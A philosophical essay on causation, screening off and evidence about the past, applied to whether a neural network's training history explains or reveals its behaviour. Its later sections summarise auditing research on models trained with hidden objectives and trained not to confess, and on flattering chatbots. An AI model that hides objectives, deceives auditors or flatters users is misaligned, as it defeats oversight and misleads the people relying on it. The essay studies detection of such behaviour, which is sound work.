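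Yablo replied to this kind of argument in "Wide Causation" (1997), which he draws on in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*. He says that X screens off Y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had X occurred without Y. The internal state does screen off what the belief is about. But later events screen off every cause that takes time to act, as the final scores screen off the weights. Adapting an argument from Bertrand Russell, Yablo points out that if being screened off disqualified a cause, no cause could come before its effect.

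Proportionality requires less, only that no part of a cause screens off the whole. If we cite "flattering weights that came from flawed feedback" as one cause, it fails, because one part of it, "flattering weights", would have produced the flattery without the rest. "Flawed feedback" by itself doesn't contain the weights, so it passes this part of the test.

On the stricter demand, which Yablo calls *superproportionality*, a cause must screen off every rival and no rival may screen it off. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, estimates how many causes would meet it. Suppose that an effect has n candidate causes, and that for any two of them, X and Y, the chance that X would have been enough without Y is one half. X survives the comparison with Y only if X would have been enough without Y and Y would not have been enough without X, which has a probability of 1/4. X survives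 all its rivals with probability (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹. Yablo treats the candidates' fates as independent and gets

P(no candidate survives) = (1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ,

which is 56 per cent for two candidates and 98 per cent for five. The fates can't be independent, though, because two candidates can never both survive. The exact figure on his other assumptions is 1 − n(1/4)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 50 per cent for two candidates and still 98 per cent for five. Yablo himself calls these statistics crude, but they show how few causes the stricter demand might leave.

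This removes one reason for thinking that history explains nothing, but it doesn't show that the circuit's function explains a reply. Yablo also describes cases in which a fact about a thinker's surroundings fits the effect better than any internal state does. A cat jumps onto a roof because it wants to get there. It could have had this desire through many different brain states, and Yablo, following W. V. Quine, thinks no manageable anatomical description would cover them all. A contestant wins a quiz because her beliefs about snack foods match the facts, and she would also have won with different questions. In an example from Timothy Williamson, a miner keeps digging because he *knows* that the mine contains gold. If he had merely inferred this from false information about where exactly the gold was, he might have discovered the mistake and stopped.

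The quiz example doesn't help the historical view much, since a replica of the contestant made by lightning would win too. The miner's knowledge matters because he will keep adjusting to what he finds. A network whose weights no longer change can't do that, and if a laboratory resumed training, the random file would adjust exactly as the trained one would. The cat example is more promising. Perhaps the sarcasm circuits in 100 models have nothing in common that anyone could state except that training produced them to detect sarcasm. Their function would then be the best way to group them, but not if researchers found a common internal property, like F in the flattering models.

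### Where every path leads to the same place

*Equilibrium explanation* (Sober, 1983) describes a way to explain how a present state came about without tracing the actual path to it. Its example is R. A. Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. An explanation of this kind might leave out training history even when the question is why a network is the way it is, where history seems most clearly relevant.

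Suppose a generation consists of 40 males and 60 females, who have 120 children. Each child has one father and one mother, so the males have 3 children each on average and the females have 2. Parents who tend to have sons therefore have more grandchildren, and if the tendency is hereditary, it spreads. When males are in the majority, parents who tend to have daughters have more grandchildren. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, the population settles at equal numbers whichever sex was more common at first. We can therefore explain today's ratio without knowing what it was a thousand generations ago, and knowing it wouldn't improve the explanation.

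Sober argued that equilibrium explanations are not causal. Skow writes in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?* that philosophers now widely reject this. On Skow's own theory, an explanation is causal if it gives information about what causes an event had, or about what it would have taken for a specific alternative to happen instead. Fisher's argument seems to qualify, because it implies that the ratio would have been different if sons had taken twice the resources to raise that daughters did. Rice (2013), in *Moving Beyond Causes*, still holds that many equilibrium explanations don't accurately represent the causes at work, while Potochnik, in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, includes them in a broadly causal account. The disagreement is about what to call these explanations, which leave out the starting point on either view.

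Gradient descent can work the same way. For example, a network might have a single weight w and an error of (w − 3)², which is smallest at w = 3. If each step subtracts 0.1 times the slope, 2(w − 3), from w, the distance from 3 shrinks by a fifth every step. After 100 steps, a run that began at −10 and a run that began at 50 are both within a hundred-millionth of 3. The error function, which is part of the training recipe, explains why the weight ends up near 3, while the starting point and the route do not.

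Now let the error be (w² − 9)², which is zero at both 3 and −3. With small enough steps, runs that start moderately above zero end at 3, and runs that start moderately below zero end at −3. Whether the starting value matters now depends on the question. It doesn't help explain why the error is nearly zero, but it does explain why w is 3 rather than −3.

Real networks have billions of weights, and only experiments can show which of their features are like the error here and which are like the sign of w. For the 200 models, the seed hardly matters to why recipe R produces flattering models, since 95 of 100 seeds give the same result, but it matters a great deal to why model 17 has its exact weights. If recipe S had led to flattery just as reliably as R, even the reward for compliments would be unnecessary for explaining why model 17 flatters. A complete record of the run would still include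 the raters approving compliments and the weights shifting after each approval, and Lewis would still count those approvals as part of the flattery's causal history.

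## What a later state shows about its past

When gradient descent has brought a weight to within a hundred-millionth of 3, you can tell almost nothing from its value about where it started. Other states are much better evidence of their past, as in the chatbot example, where finding flattering weights was good evidence of flawed feedback. Geologists, detectives and evolutionary biologists often reason from present to past like this, and philosophers have argued about how far such reasoning can go.

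### Many traces for each event

Lewis (1979) described an *asymmetry of overdetermination* between past and future. An event usually has many effects, and many small groups of them are each enough to establish that it happened, but hardly any small group of earlier conditions is enough to establish that it will happen. *Historical science, experimental science, and the scientific method* (Cleland, 2001) gives the example of a volcanic eruption, which leaves ash, pumice, basalt and gas. A geologist can infer an eruption from a tiny part of this material, but predicting one is much harder because it depends on many conditions, some of them unknown.

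Cleland also points out that a perfect crime is hard to commit. The criminal would have to remove footprints, fingerprints, flakes of skin and disturbed dust, each separately. Before the crime, the criminal could have prevented all of these traces by not firing the gun.

In Lewis's version of the asymmetry, the traces guarantee that the event happened. Cleland allows that they might only make it highly probable, which is enough for her defense of the sciences of the past against critics such as Henry Gee. Gee, an editor of *Nature*, wrote in 1999 that hypotheses about the remote past are unscientific because nobody can test them by experiment. Cleland replies that each kind of science uses the evidence available to it. Experimenters can repeat a test, but unknown conditions might distort the result, so they spend much of their time controlling for them. Geologists can't rerun the past, but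 they can expect it to have left many traces, and they can look for one that decides between their hypotheses.

Cleland calls such a trace a *smoking gun*. On her account, researchers start with a puzzling set of traces and propose rival hypotheses about what caused them. Then they search for a further trace that one or more of the hypotheses explain better than the others do. They may have to repeat this several times, and the true hypothesis may not be among those they propose.

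### The end of the Cretaceous

About 66 million years ago, the dinosaurs died out along with an estimated 75 to 85 per cent of all species. In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, Cleland (2011) describes how scientists found the cause. Before 1980, palaeontologists took many explanations seriously, including disease, climate change, volcanoes, a nearby supernova and a meteorite. The evidence didn't strongly favour any of them, and most palaeontologists suspected they would never know which was right.

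A thin layer of clay between two layers of limestone marks the end of the Cretaceous period around the world. The geologist Walter Alvarez wanted to know how long this clay had taken to settle. His father Luis, a physicist, suggested measuring its iridium, a metal that meteoritic dust brings to Earth at a steady rate, so more iridium would mean a longer time. They expected very little, but the clay contained 30 times as much iridium as the limestone on either side, and researchers later found 1,000 times the background level at some North American sites.

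Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust because most of it sank towards the centre while the planet was forming, but many asteroids and comets are rich in it. Disease, climate change and the other explanations couldn't account for the excess. That left a meteorite or volcanoes, which bring material up from the mantle. The volcanic hypothesis had some independent support, because lava had covered at least a million square kilometres of India at about the right time.

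Quartz in the same clay allowed scientists to decide between the two explanations. Researchers found many grains with sets of parallel fractures that crossed one another. Only enormous pressure produces this pattern, and at the time scientists knew it only from meteor craters and the sites of nuclear explosions. Fieldwork failed to confirm that violent eruptions could produce it too. The iridium and the quartz together convinced most scientists that a meteorite 10 to 15 kilometres wide had hit the Earth.

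This didn't show that the impact killed the dinosaurs. The fossil record was too coarse to distinguish extinctions within a few years from extinctions spread over 10,000 or even 500,000 years, and some fossils suggested that species were already disappearing before the impact. Palaeontologists looked more closely at the rocks on both sides of the clay. Ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals, continued up to the boundary and then vanished. Pollen from flowering plants was abundant up to the boundary, but above it researchers found mostly fern spores. Ferns are among the first plants to colonise devastated land, as botanists saw after the eruption of Mount St Helens. These findings persuaded most palaeontologists that the extinction had been sudden and worldwide.

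Cleland disagrees with the common view that the discovery of the Chicxulub crater in Mexico, which is about 200 kilometres across, was the turning point. A local crater is hard to connect with a worldwide extinction, whereas the iridium and shocked quartz were in rocks all over the world. Oceans also cover 70 per cent of the Earth, and the movement of the sea floor would almost certainly have destroyed a crater there. Geologists who already believed in the impact would therefore not have been surprised if nobody had ever found one.

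### Traces that nobody can read

In *Historical geology* (2013), Derek Turner accepts that Cleland's description fits much of the practice of historical geology, but argues that important kinds of historical research don't involve a search for a smoking gun. He had raised a more basic objection in 2005. Overdetermination is a relation between an event and its effects, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find those effects or interpret them. An event can therefore be overdetermined and still be unknowable to us. For example, light reflected off a living dinosaur into space would still carry information about the animal's skin colour, but nobody can catch up with the light.

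Turner's example was also the colour of dinosaurs. Given what scientists knew in 2005 about how bodies decay and fossilise, it was reasonable to think that no evidence of colour had survived. By 2010, palaeontologists had learned to recognise fossilised melanosomes, the tiny packets in which cells store pigment, and had used them to infer the colouring of *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur. Turner was wrong about this case, but his general point still holds, because the melanosomes were no use as evidence until somebody knew how to read them. Other features of the past may have left no surviving trace.

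Cleland agrees that the information in traces degrades with time and may vanish altogether, which she says is why historical scientists work so hard to sharpen faint traces in the laboratory. The disagreement is therefore about how much survives. Aviezer Tucker treats this as an empirical question that each science has to settle for its own subject. That seems right to me, because we can't work out from the asymmetry alone how fast ash washes away or DNA breaks down.

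Scientists can also have evidence about past events that left no usable traces of their own, because past events depended on one another. For example, glaciers at Milford Sound in New Zealand left ridges of rubble called moraines. Glaciers can exist only in a cold enough climate, so a geologist who infers the glaciers from the moraines can also infer something about the temperature, even if the temperature left no other mark nearby. Similarly, if we can show that a chatbot descends from a particular public model, the data used to train that model are part of the chatbot's history, whether or not anyone can find traces of them in its weights.

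### How information is lost

Suppose a system has two states, 0 and 1, and switches to the other state with probability 0.1 at each step. After one step, it is in its starting state with probability 0.9. After two steps, it is in its starting state if it never switched or switched twice, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. After n steps, the probability is (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which approaches one half as n grows, so guessing the starting state from the current one becomes little better than a coin toss.

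Suppose 100 copies start in the same state and then switch independently. We observe all of them and guess that they started in the state most of them are in now, tossing a coin if there is a tie.

| Steps since the start | One system agrees with its start | Information about the start in one system (bits) | Majority of 100 copies is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 | over 99.9% |
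| 10 | 55% | 0.008 | 86% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 | 55% |

After ten steps, one system is almost useless as evidence, but 100 of them are still fairly good. This is the part of the asymmetry of overdetermination that helps historical scientists, since a worldwide layer of clay provides a very large number of copies. But the number of copies needed grows quickly with time, and after 20 steps it takes nearly 9,000 to be right 86 per cent of the time.

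The third column gives the *mutual information* between the present and starting states, assuming that both starting states are equally likely. For two variables X and Y it is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero when the variables are independent, and it is the same in both directions, so X tells us as much about Y as Y does about X.

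In *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, Sober and Steel (2014) use two theorems about mutual information to study what the present can show about the past. The first is the *data processing inequality*. If a nearer cause P screens off a remote cause D from an effect E, then I(D; E) is no greater than either I(D; P) or I(P; E). *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to information theory, compares this inequality with the second law of thermodynamics, since entropy grows and information shrinks.

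The proof takes two lines. The information that P and E together give about D can be split up in two ways:

I(D; P) + I(D; E | P) = I(D; E) + I(D; P | E)

I(D; E | P) is the information E adds about D for someone who already knows P. Screening off makes this zero, and I(D; P | E) can't be negative, so I(D; P) is at least as large as I(D; E).

In the chatbot example, the feedback and the type of weights share about 0.40 bits of information, the type of weights and a reply share 0.39, and the feedback and a reply share only 0.18. Someone who has seen one reply and then learns the type of weights gains another 0.22 bits about the feedback. A chatbot's replies can't contain more information about its training than its final weights do, however many questions we ask, as long as there is no side route. This doesn't mean that anyone can extract that information from the weights.

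The inequality applies only along a single chain. Sober and Steel point out that the present can be better evidence about an ancient event than about a recent one if the ancient event has more descendants. In the table, a guess based on all 100 copies is right 86 per cent of the time about the state they shared ten steps ago. A guess about one copy's state five steps ago is right 66 per cent of the time, because that state has only one descendant.

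Sober and Steel's second theorem concerns systems with a finite number of states, in which each state screens off the earlier ones. If such a system always has at least some minimum positive probability of getting from any state to any other within a fixed number of steps, the mutual information between its past and present falls towards zero at least exponentially fast. In the switching system, for example, each step after the first few leaves only about 64 per cent of the remaining information.

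The loss is not always complete, because some systems have states that they can't leave. Sober and Steel consider a population in which each individual has one of two traits, A or B, and individuals reproduce and die at random. Without mutation, everyone eventually has the same trait, and the population stays that way. If everyone now has A, this supports the hypothesis that 95 per cent of the population had A in the distant past 19 times as strongly as the hypothesis that 5 per cent did, no matter how much time has passed. They quote a convention that a ratio of 8 counts as strong evidence.

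A network's training can similarly preserve some facts about its start and lose others. With the earlier error (w² − 9)², the final weight shows whether the run began above or below zero, but not how far. With (w − 3)², even the starting weight's sign is lost, although every step was deterministic. As Sober and Steel note, determinism alone doesn't let us recover the past, because different pasts must also lead to different presents.

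How much a later state shows about its past depends on the kind of process as well as the time elapsed. If natural selection had favoured A, A would probably have spread to everyone even if it had been rare, so finding it everywhere would be weaker evidence that it was once common. If selection had worked against A, the same finding would be stronger evidence. Charles Darwin made a related point about ancestry. Whales and fish both have fins, but fins are so useful in water that unrelated animals can easily evolve them. Useless or harmful similarities are much better evidence of a common ancestor. Sober and Steel give a formula for the strength of this evidence. If a trait has probability p in a species, two species with a very recent common ancestor both have it with probability about p, and two unrelated species both have it with probability p². Sharing the trait therefore favours common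 ancestry by a factor of about 1/p, which is 2 for a trait with probability 0.5 and 100 for a trait with probability 0.01.

By the same reasoning, good grammar is poor evidence about how a chatbot was trained, because nearly every training recipe produces it. A habit of mentioning goblins is much better evidence, because few recipes would produce that habit.

### When evidence and explanation come apart

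A cause can explain a later state even if that state doesn't show which cause produced it. If lightning burns down one house and an arsonist burns down another, the ashes may be identical. They then don't favour lightning over arson, but lightning still explains the first fire. Likewise, a laboratory that trained a weight w to minimise the error (w − 3)² would end with a weight of 3, and so would one that used 2(w − 3)². Nobody could tell from the final weight which error a laboratory used, but the error it used still explains the result.

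The ashes are still weak evidence of lightning, because a fire makes lightning more probable, but they are also evidence of arson.

Conversely, a trace can reveal an event that doesn't explain what we want to know. The blue spot on Hitchcock's cue ball shows that somebody chalked the cue, but not why the shot succeeded. Some developers hide a pattern called a watermark in a network's weights to identify whose network it is. A watermark can show where a chatbot came from without explaining anything the chatbot writes. Scientists didn't think the iridium had killed the ammonites. The iridium was a by-product of the impact, and they needed the fossils to connect the impact with the extinction.

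### Recovering the training of a network

Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to infer a network's training history from the finished network. One approach uses its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Twenty had been trained on false facts, for instance about baking cakes, six on harmful advice, and six to play a guessing game about a secret word. The last had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers.

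The method compares a fine-tuned model with its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. It averages the difference between the two models' activations over the first five words or word fragments of each text. Converting this average into words gave "cat" and "kitty" for the model that had a preference for cats. Scaling up the average and adding it to the model's activations also made the subject of the fine-tuning appear in its output. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began to write about "cozy cat coffee".

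An AI agent based on GPT-5 then had to work out what each model had learned, and another language model graded its answers. With the activation results and five questions to the models, the agent found the broad purpose for 91 per cent of them. Agents that could only chat with the models found it for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. The result shows that activations can be much easier to interpret than replies when working out what a model has learned. The data processing inequality doesn't predict the gap between 91 and 39 per cent, because it limits how much information the replies could contain, not how much an agent finds in 50 questions.

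The traces were strong because the training was narrow. Every example had the same subject, so the model could do better on all of them by always leaning towards that subject. When the researchers mixed the fine-tuning text with an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer averaged above 2 out of 5 in any setting. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A reward for compliments in a commercial chatbot's training would be mixed with much other training, so this method might well miss it.

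Activations can also show the order in which a model learned things. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Richard Turner and Krueger (2025) took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so that the model couldn't recognise anyone from its earlier training. They divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned a small Llama model from Meta on one group after another. Then they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses only the activations, to tell people in the first group from people in the last. The probe was right more than 90 per cent of the time, including for people who weren't in its training data.

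Groups trained consecutively were harder to tell apart, especially early ones. When the researchers trained the model again on an old group, that group's activations moved to the "most recent" end of the scale, so the scale seems to track when the model last trained on a group more than when it first did. Training for 15 passes through a group instead of 5 also made it look more recent, so a probe could wrongly label a heavily trained group as a late one.

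The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together, so nothing in the training rewarded keeping the groups apart. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63 per cent, mostly in the first few passes, and then hardly changed. In the switching system it would have kept falling towards 50. The researchers suggest that gradient descent may leave a distinction in place if it doesn't interfere with the objective. The result also holds for other small models, but the probes had to be trained on people whose place in the order the researchers already knew.

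A third line of research tests whether one model was derived from another. Developers often start from a public model and fine-tune it, shrink it or merge it with others, and they don't always report this. According to *modelDNA* (2026), more than 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, have no documented parent. Its tool samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compares them with those of known models. For one merged model, it recovered the published mixing proportions to within 0.011.

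Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, test whether two models share an ancestor by comparing their weights. Many networks consist of blocks that each add a correction to their input. Multiplying the weights of one block together gives a square matrix M with d rows, which they split into two parts:

M = (tr M / d) I + E

Here tr M is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal of M, I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and E is the remainder. Training makes the first part large in every network of this kind, related or not, so its size is no more evidence of a common origin than the fins of whales and fish are. The comparison therefore uses only the remainders E.

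One benchmark used small language models with about 30 million weights each, and descendants made from them by further training, pruning and rounding the weights. In every comparison, related pairs scored higher than unrelated ones. A score based on the first part alone did slightly worse than chance. Simple measures of the distance between weights also worked in easy cases, but became less reliable or failed when someone had disguised a copy by rearranging its weights without changing its behaviour. This rearrangement didn't change the new score.

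The benchmark also included *distilled* models, which start from fresh random weights and learn to imitate another model's output. They scored near zero, although they behaved like the model they had copied, so the score detects inherited weights rather than similar behaviour. A fine-tuned descendant may behave quite differently from its parent and still score high. This makes the score useful for establishing ownership, but it also means that a high score doesn't explain why two models both flatter their users. The method works only for models of the same size and design, and it doesn't show which came first. In tests on ten full-sized public models, three related to Meta's LLaMA-2 and seven unrelated, the method classified all of them correctly.

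*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers which model came first from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning a model on a task makes it assign higher probabilities to that task's examples, and later models descended from it inherit the increase. A model should therefore have improved on exactly one task compared with its parent and on two compared with its grandparent, and it should be worse on one task than its own child. The method scores every possible parent-child pair on this basis and picks the family tree with the highest total score.

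They tested it on 25 family trees of seven or nine models each, made from three original models and seven tasks. Given the actual training examples, the method found the right parent for 74 per cent of the models, while guessing would be right for about 17 per cent in a tree of seven. The method needs to be told which model is the original, although the researchers describe a way to estimate which one it is. It also needs a complete list of the tasks that anyone might have used, and it assumes that no model in the family is missing and that nobody has merged two models. The investigators of the Cretaceous extinction had no such list of possible causes and had to come up with the meteorite hypothesis themselves.

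## What history shows about a state that cannot be fully read

How a model was trained can also be evidence about its weights. Developers usually know a good deal about how they trained a model and much less about what its weights will do, because nobody can spot a tendency to flatter by looking at billions of numbers. In the chatbot example, learning that the feedback was flawed can help real developers, because they don't know the type of weights and their tests are sometimes wrong. It would be useless to someone who already knew the type.

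### An imperfect test

Suppose a test for flattering weights is positive for 70 per cent of the models that have them and 10 per cent of the models that don't. Among models trained on flawed feedback, 9 have flattering weights for every 1 that doesn't. A positive result is seven times as likely with flattering weights as without them (0.7 against 0.1), so it raises the odds from 9:1 to 63:1. A negative result is three times as likely without them (0.9 against 0.3), so it lowers the odds from 9:1 to 3:1. For models trained on clean feedback, the odds start at 1:4 and become 7:4 after a positive result or 1:12 after a negative one.

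Odds of 3:1 mean a probability of 0.75. If a model trained on flawed feedback has a negative result, the probability that it flatters a given user is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1, or about 0.63. The same calculation gives the other entries.

| What one knows about the weights | Flattery, feedback unknown | Flattery, flawed feedback | Flattery, clean feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.485 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
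| Positive test | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Negative test | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Flattering type | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Other type | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

After a positive test, knowing whether a model was trained on flawed or clean feedback still shifts the predicted chance of flattery by 0.24. After a negative test, it shifts it by 0.47, almost as much as the 0.49 without any test. A model trained on flawed feedback that tests negative is more likely to flatter than one trained on clean feedback that tests positive.

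The training history still helps predict a model's behaviour after a test because the test result only summarises the weights. Models that behave differently can get the same result, just as "not a carrier" covered both a healthy Alice and one with haemophilia, and the history affects how probable each of them is. The history adds less when the test is better. If the test caught 99 per cent of flattering weights and raised a false alarm for 1 per cent of the others, knowing the feedback would shift the prediction by only 0.06 after a negative result and 0.03 after a positive one. Repeating a poor test helps less than it seems to, because the same test run on the same file will often give the same wrong result.

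### Having the file without knowing what it does

The training history can still be useful to a developer who has the whole file and so knows W completely. The equation P(B | W, H) = P(B | W) applies to somebody who has also worked out everything that follows from W. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, it isn't obvious how to get from perfect knowledge of the numbers to predicting and controlling what the network does.

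Bayesian probability theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, usually assumes that a rational person already knows every logical and mathematical fact. Roche and Sober (2013), in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, grant that screening off is therefore a bad test of whether such facts are relevant. If you know O and discover that O logically implies H, you should become more confident in H, even though O already screens off the discovery in the idealised calculation. A developer who hasn't examined a file of weights is in much the same position, since what the weights do with a given prompt is a mathematical fact she hasn't worked out.

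She can find out how the model responds to any one prompt by running the model, but she can't do this for every prompt. A vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 fragments. In practice, she knows how the model responded to the prompts that somebody has tried, which is also a summary.

How much the training history adds to testing depends on the question. If a tester wants to know what the model says to one particular prompt, she can run it. If she wants to know how often it flatters typical users, 1,000 typical prompts will usually give the rate to within about 3 percentage points, and the training history then adds very little. But if only one prompt in 10,000 sets off a behaviour, a run of 1,000 prompts would miss it about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the model learned the behaviour, because she knows that somebody slipped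 examples of it into the training data. Then 1,000 prompts that don't set it off should leave her 89 per cent sure.

None of this makes the history part of an explanation. The developer uses it as a sign of what the weights contain, as a sailor who can't observe the air pressure directly uses a barometer. If she could read the weights, she could ignore the history. Similarly, if another model trained with the same recipe flatters, that is evidence about hers, but nobody would say it explains why hers flatters. A defender of Salmon's screening-off rule can therefore accept this whole argument. But the flattery's dependence on the feedback doesn't vary with anyone's ability to read weights, since clean feedback would have made flattery rarer however good the available tests are.

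### Searching for hidden behaviour

In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams found a hidden objective that the researchers had trained into a language model. This result alone doesn't show how much it helps to know how a model was trained. Teams can differ in skill and in whether they are allowed to inspect the weights, search the training data or only chat with the model, and four teams are too few to separate these effects.

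Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared methods on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to some country. Half of the models learned their behaviour from chats that demonstrate it, and the other half from invented documents reporting that the model behaves this way. They then trained all the models not to confess, using one of two methods, the stricter of which explicitly penalised confessions.

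An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the agent could only chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of attempts. It reliably found behaviours that appear in ordinary replies, including flattery, but it identified a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64 attempts. This fits the difference between common and rare behaviour in the developer's case.

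The most successful tool was a helper model that wrote many different openings, which the target model then continued as plain text rather than as a chat. This raised the overall success rate to 58 per cent, but the rate was much higher for models trained on documents than for models trained on demonstrations. For models trained on documents, it was 86.6 per cent with the milder training against confession and 82.6 per cent with the stricter kind. Since all four groups were the same size, the average for models trained on demonstrations must have been about 31 per cent.

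An auditor who finds nothing needs to know how the developers trained the model. If half of all models hide something and the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that a model hides something after a failed search is about 13 per cent if it was trained on documents and about 41 per cent if it was trained on demonstrations. The training matters because different methods produce different weights, and some weights are easier to investigate than others. Knowing only that a model hides something is therefore not enough to make its training irrelevant to the outcome of the search.

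The assumption about false alarms is generous. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show what the agent would have reported about a model without one. The researchers also knew the right answer and could check ten guesses against it, which a real auditor can't do.

Sheshadri and colleagues varied the agent's tools but not its knowledge of the training. To measure how much that knowledge helps, one would have to give the same agent the same models, tools and time, and add the training record in half of the attempts. They have released their models and training data, so others could run this experiment. With the record, the agent might find the hidden behaviour too easily in the models trained on demonstrations, because half of the 6,000 chats used to train each one show it. In a commercial training run, the few relevant examples might lie among billions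 of others.

Before a model exists, predictions about it can only be based on its planned training. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026), in *TuneAhead*, predict how well a fine-tuned model will perform from a description of the dataset and a short trial run. Over more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs on a single model, their predictions were better than those of several existing methods, including one that extrapolates from the start of the run. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) uses a kind of controlled comparison that would suit auditing. It keeps the predictor's design fixed and supplies facts about the dataset, signals from early in the run, or both, so that any difference in accuracy comes from the information. Both papers are about performance rather than hidden behaviour. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) proposes a method for predicting unintended behaviour.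 It condenses the training data into a compact set of activations, adds these to the original model's activations while it answers test questions, and uses the resulting answers to forecast what training would do.

### Is a good explanation also better evidence?

An auditor who sees a chatbot flatter somebody may suspect flawed feedback partly because it would explain the flattery. According to *inference to the best explanation*, she is right, because a hypothesis deserves more belief if it would explain the evidence well. Charles Darwin argued for natural selection this way, saying that a false theory could hardly explain so many facts so satisfactorily.

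Roche and Sober deny that the explanation counts for anything extra, and they use screening off to argue this. In their 2017 paper *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?*, they imagine a large random sample of people over 50. Of the whole sample, 30 per cent were heavy smokers before they turned 50, and of those who later got lung cancer, 70 per cent were. Joe, who was not in the sample, gets lung cancer after 50. This should raise your probability that he smoked heavily from about 0.3 to about 0.7. Then you learn that *if* Joe smoked heavily and got lung cancer, the smoking would explain the cancer. Write S for the smoking, L for the lung cancer and X for this last piece of information. Their thesis is that

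P(S | L, X) = P(S | L).

The cancer screens off X from the smoking. The sample shows how many people with lung cancer smoked heavily, and X gives no reason to revise that figure.

The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. If he had been right, Joe's smoking would not explain his cancer, but the same sample would still make it 70 per cent probable that he had smoked. Similarly, because the figures for the chatbot and the barometer match, one flattering reply is as good evidence of flawed feedback as one storm is of a falling barometer, although the feedback is a cause and the barometer isn't. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to intervene, because persuading people to stop smoking will prevent some cancers if smoking causes them, but not if Fisher was right.

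One reply is that an explanation can support a belief without changing its probability. In an example from McCain and Poston's *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations*, Sally and Tom draw five blue and five red balls from an urn of 1,000. Both should give the next ball a probability of 0.5 of being blue. But only Sally knows that the balls would explode if the urn held unequal numbers of each colour. If the next ten balls are all blue, Tom should change his mind but Sally shouldn't. Her belief is more *resilient*, and McCain and Poston credit this to her having an explanation. Roche and Sober (2014), in *Explanatoriness and evidence*, answer that her knowledge about the explosion is enough to account for the resilience. That seems correct, although this knowledge is a little hard to separate from the explanation, since the fact about the explosion also explains the equal numbers.

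McCain and Poston also object that Newton's theory gained support from explaining the planets' orbits, where there was no frequency data. Roche and Sober reply that the theory gained support because it implied the orbits. Someone who had already taken this into account would have no reason to raise the theory's probability again on learning that it also explains them. They make a similar point in 2017 with an example from genetics. Jack and Jill are either full siblings or father and daughter, and in both cases the chance that Jill has a rare gene, given that Jack has one copy, is one half. If you learn that Jack's gene would explain Jill's, you can conclude that he is her father, but the chance that she has the gene is still one half.

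Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, attacks the smoking case. He argues that the statistics are relevant to Joe only because they are evidence of a connection between smoking and cancer, whether one causes the other or something else causes both. Without a connection, the pattern in the sample would be a fluke, and we shouldn't expect Joe to fit it. Learning that smoking causes cancer rules out the fluke, so it makes Joe's smoking more probable. Roche and Sober deny that an unexplained pattern must be a fluke. For example, if bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice have both risen for two centuries for unrelated reasons, high bread prices will still reliably tend to coincide with high water.

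Climenhaga notes in passing that the gap he describes shrinks as the sample grows, and a small calculation suggests that this settles much of the dispute. Suppose you think it equally likely that there is a connection, so that 70 per cent of lung cancer patients smoked heavily, and that there is none, so that 30 per cent did. You then look at some patients:

- If 2 of 3 patients smoked heavily, the probability that Joe did is 0.58. Learning that smoking causes cancer raises it to 0.70.
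- If 7 of 10 did, the probability is already 0.69, and the same information raises it to 0.70.
- If 700 of 1,000 did, the information makes no noticeable difference.

Roche and Sober are right when statistics are plentiful, but Climenhaga is right when they are scarce. Most people outside the large laboratories lack training records for more than a handful of chatbots, so learning that rewards for compliments make models flatter users should strengthen their inference from a chatbot's flattery to flawed feedback in its training.

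In their 2019 paper *Inference to the Best Explanation and the Screening-Off Challenge*, Roche and Sober limit their thesis to many realistic cases with frequency data, and extend it from explanations in general to the *best* explanation. Suppose a patient has pleurisy and a rash on his cheeks. Lupus would explain both symptoms, while the alternative needs two illnesses, flu and a rare genetic disorder called Bloom's disease. Many philosophers would call lupus the better explanation because it is more unified. But if lupus and the combination of flu and Bloom's disease each have a probability of 9 per cent among people with these symptoms, Roche and Sober argue that the greater unity of the lupus hypothesis is no reason to think it more probable. Even someone who disagrees would hardly raise the probability of lupus above one half, as the rule of believing the best explanation requires.

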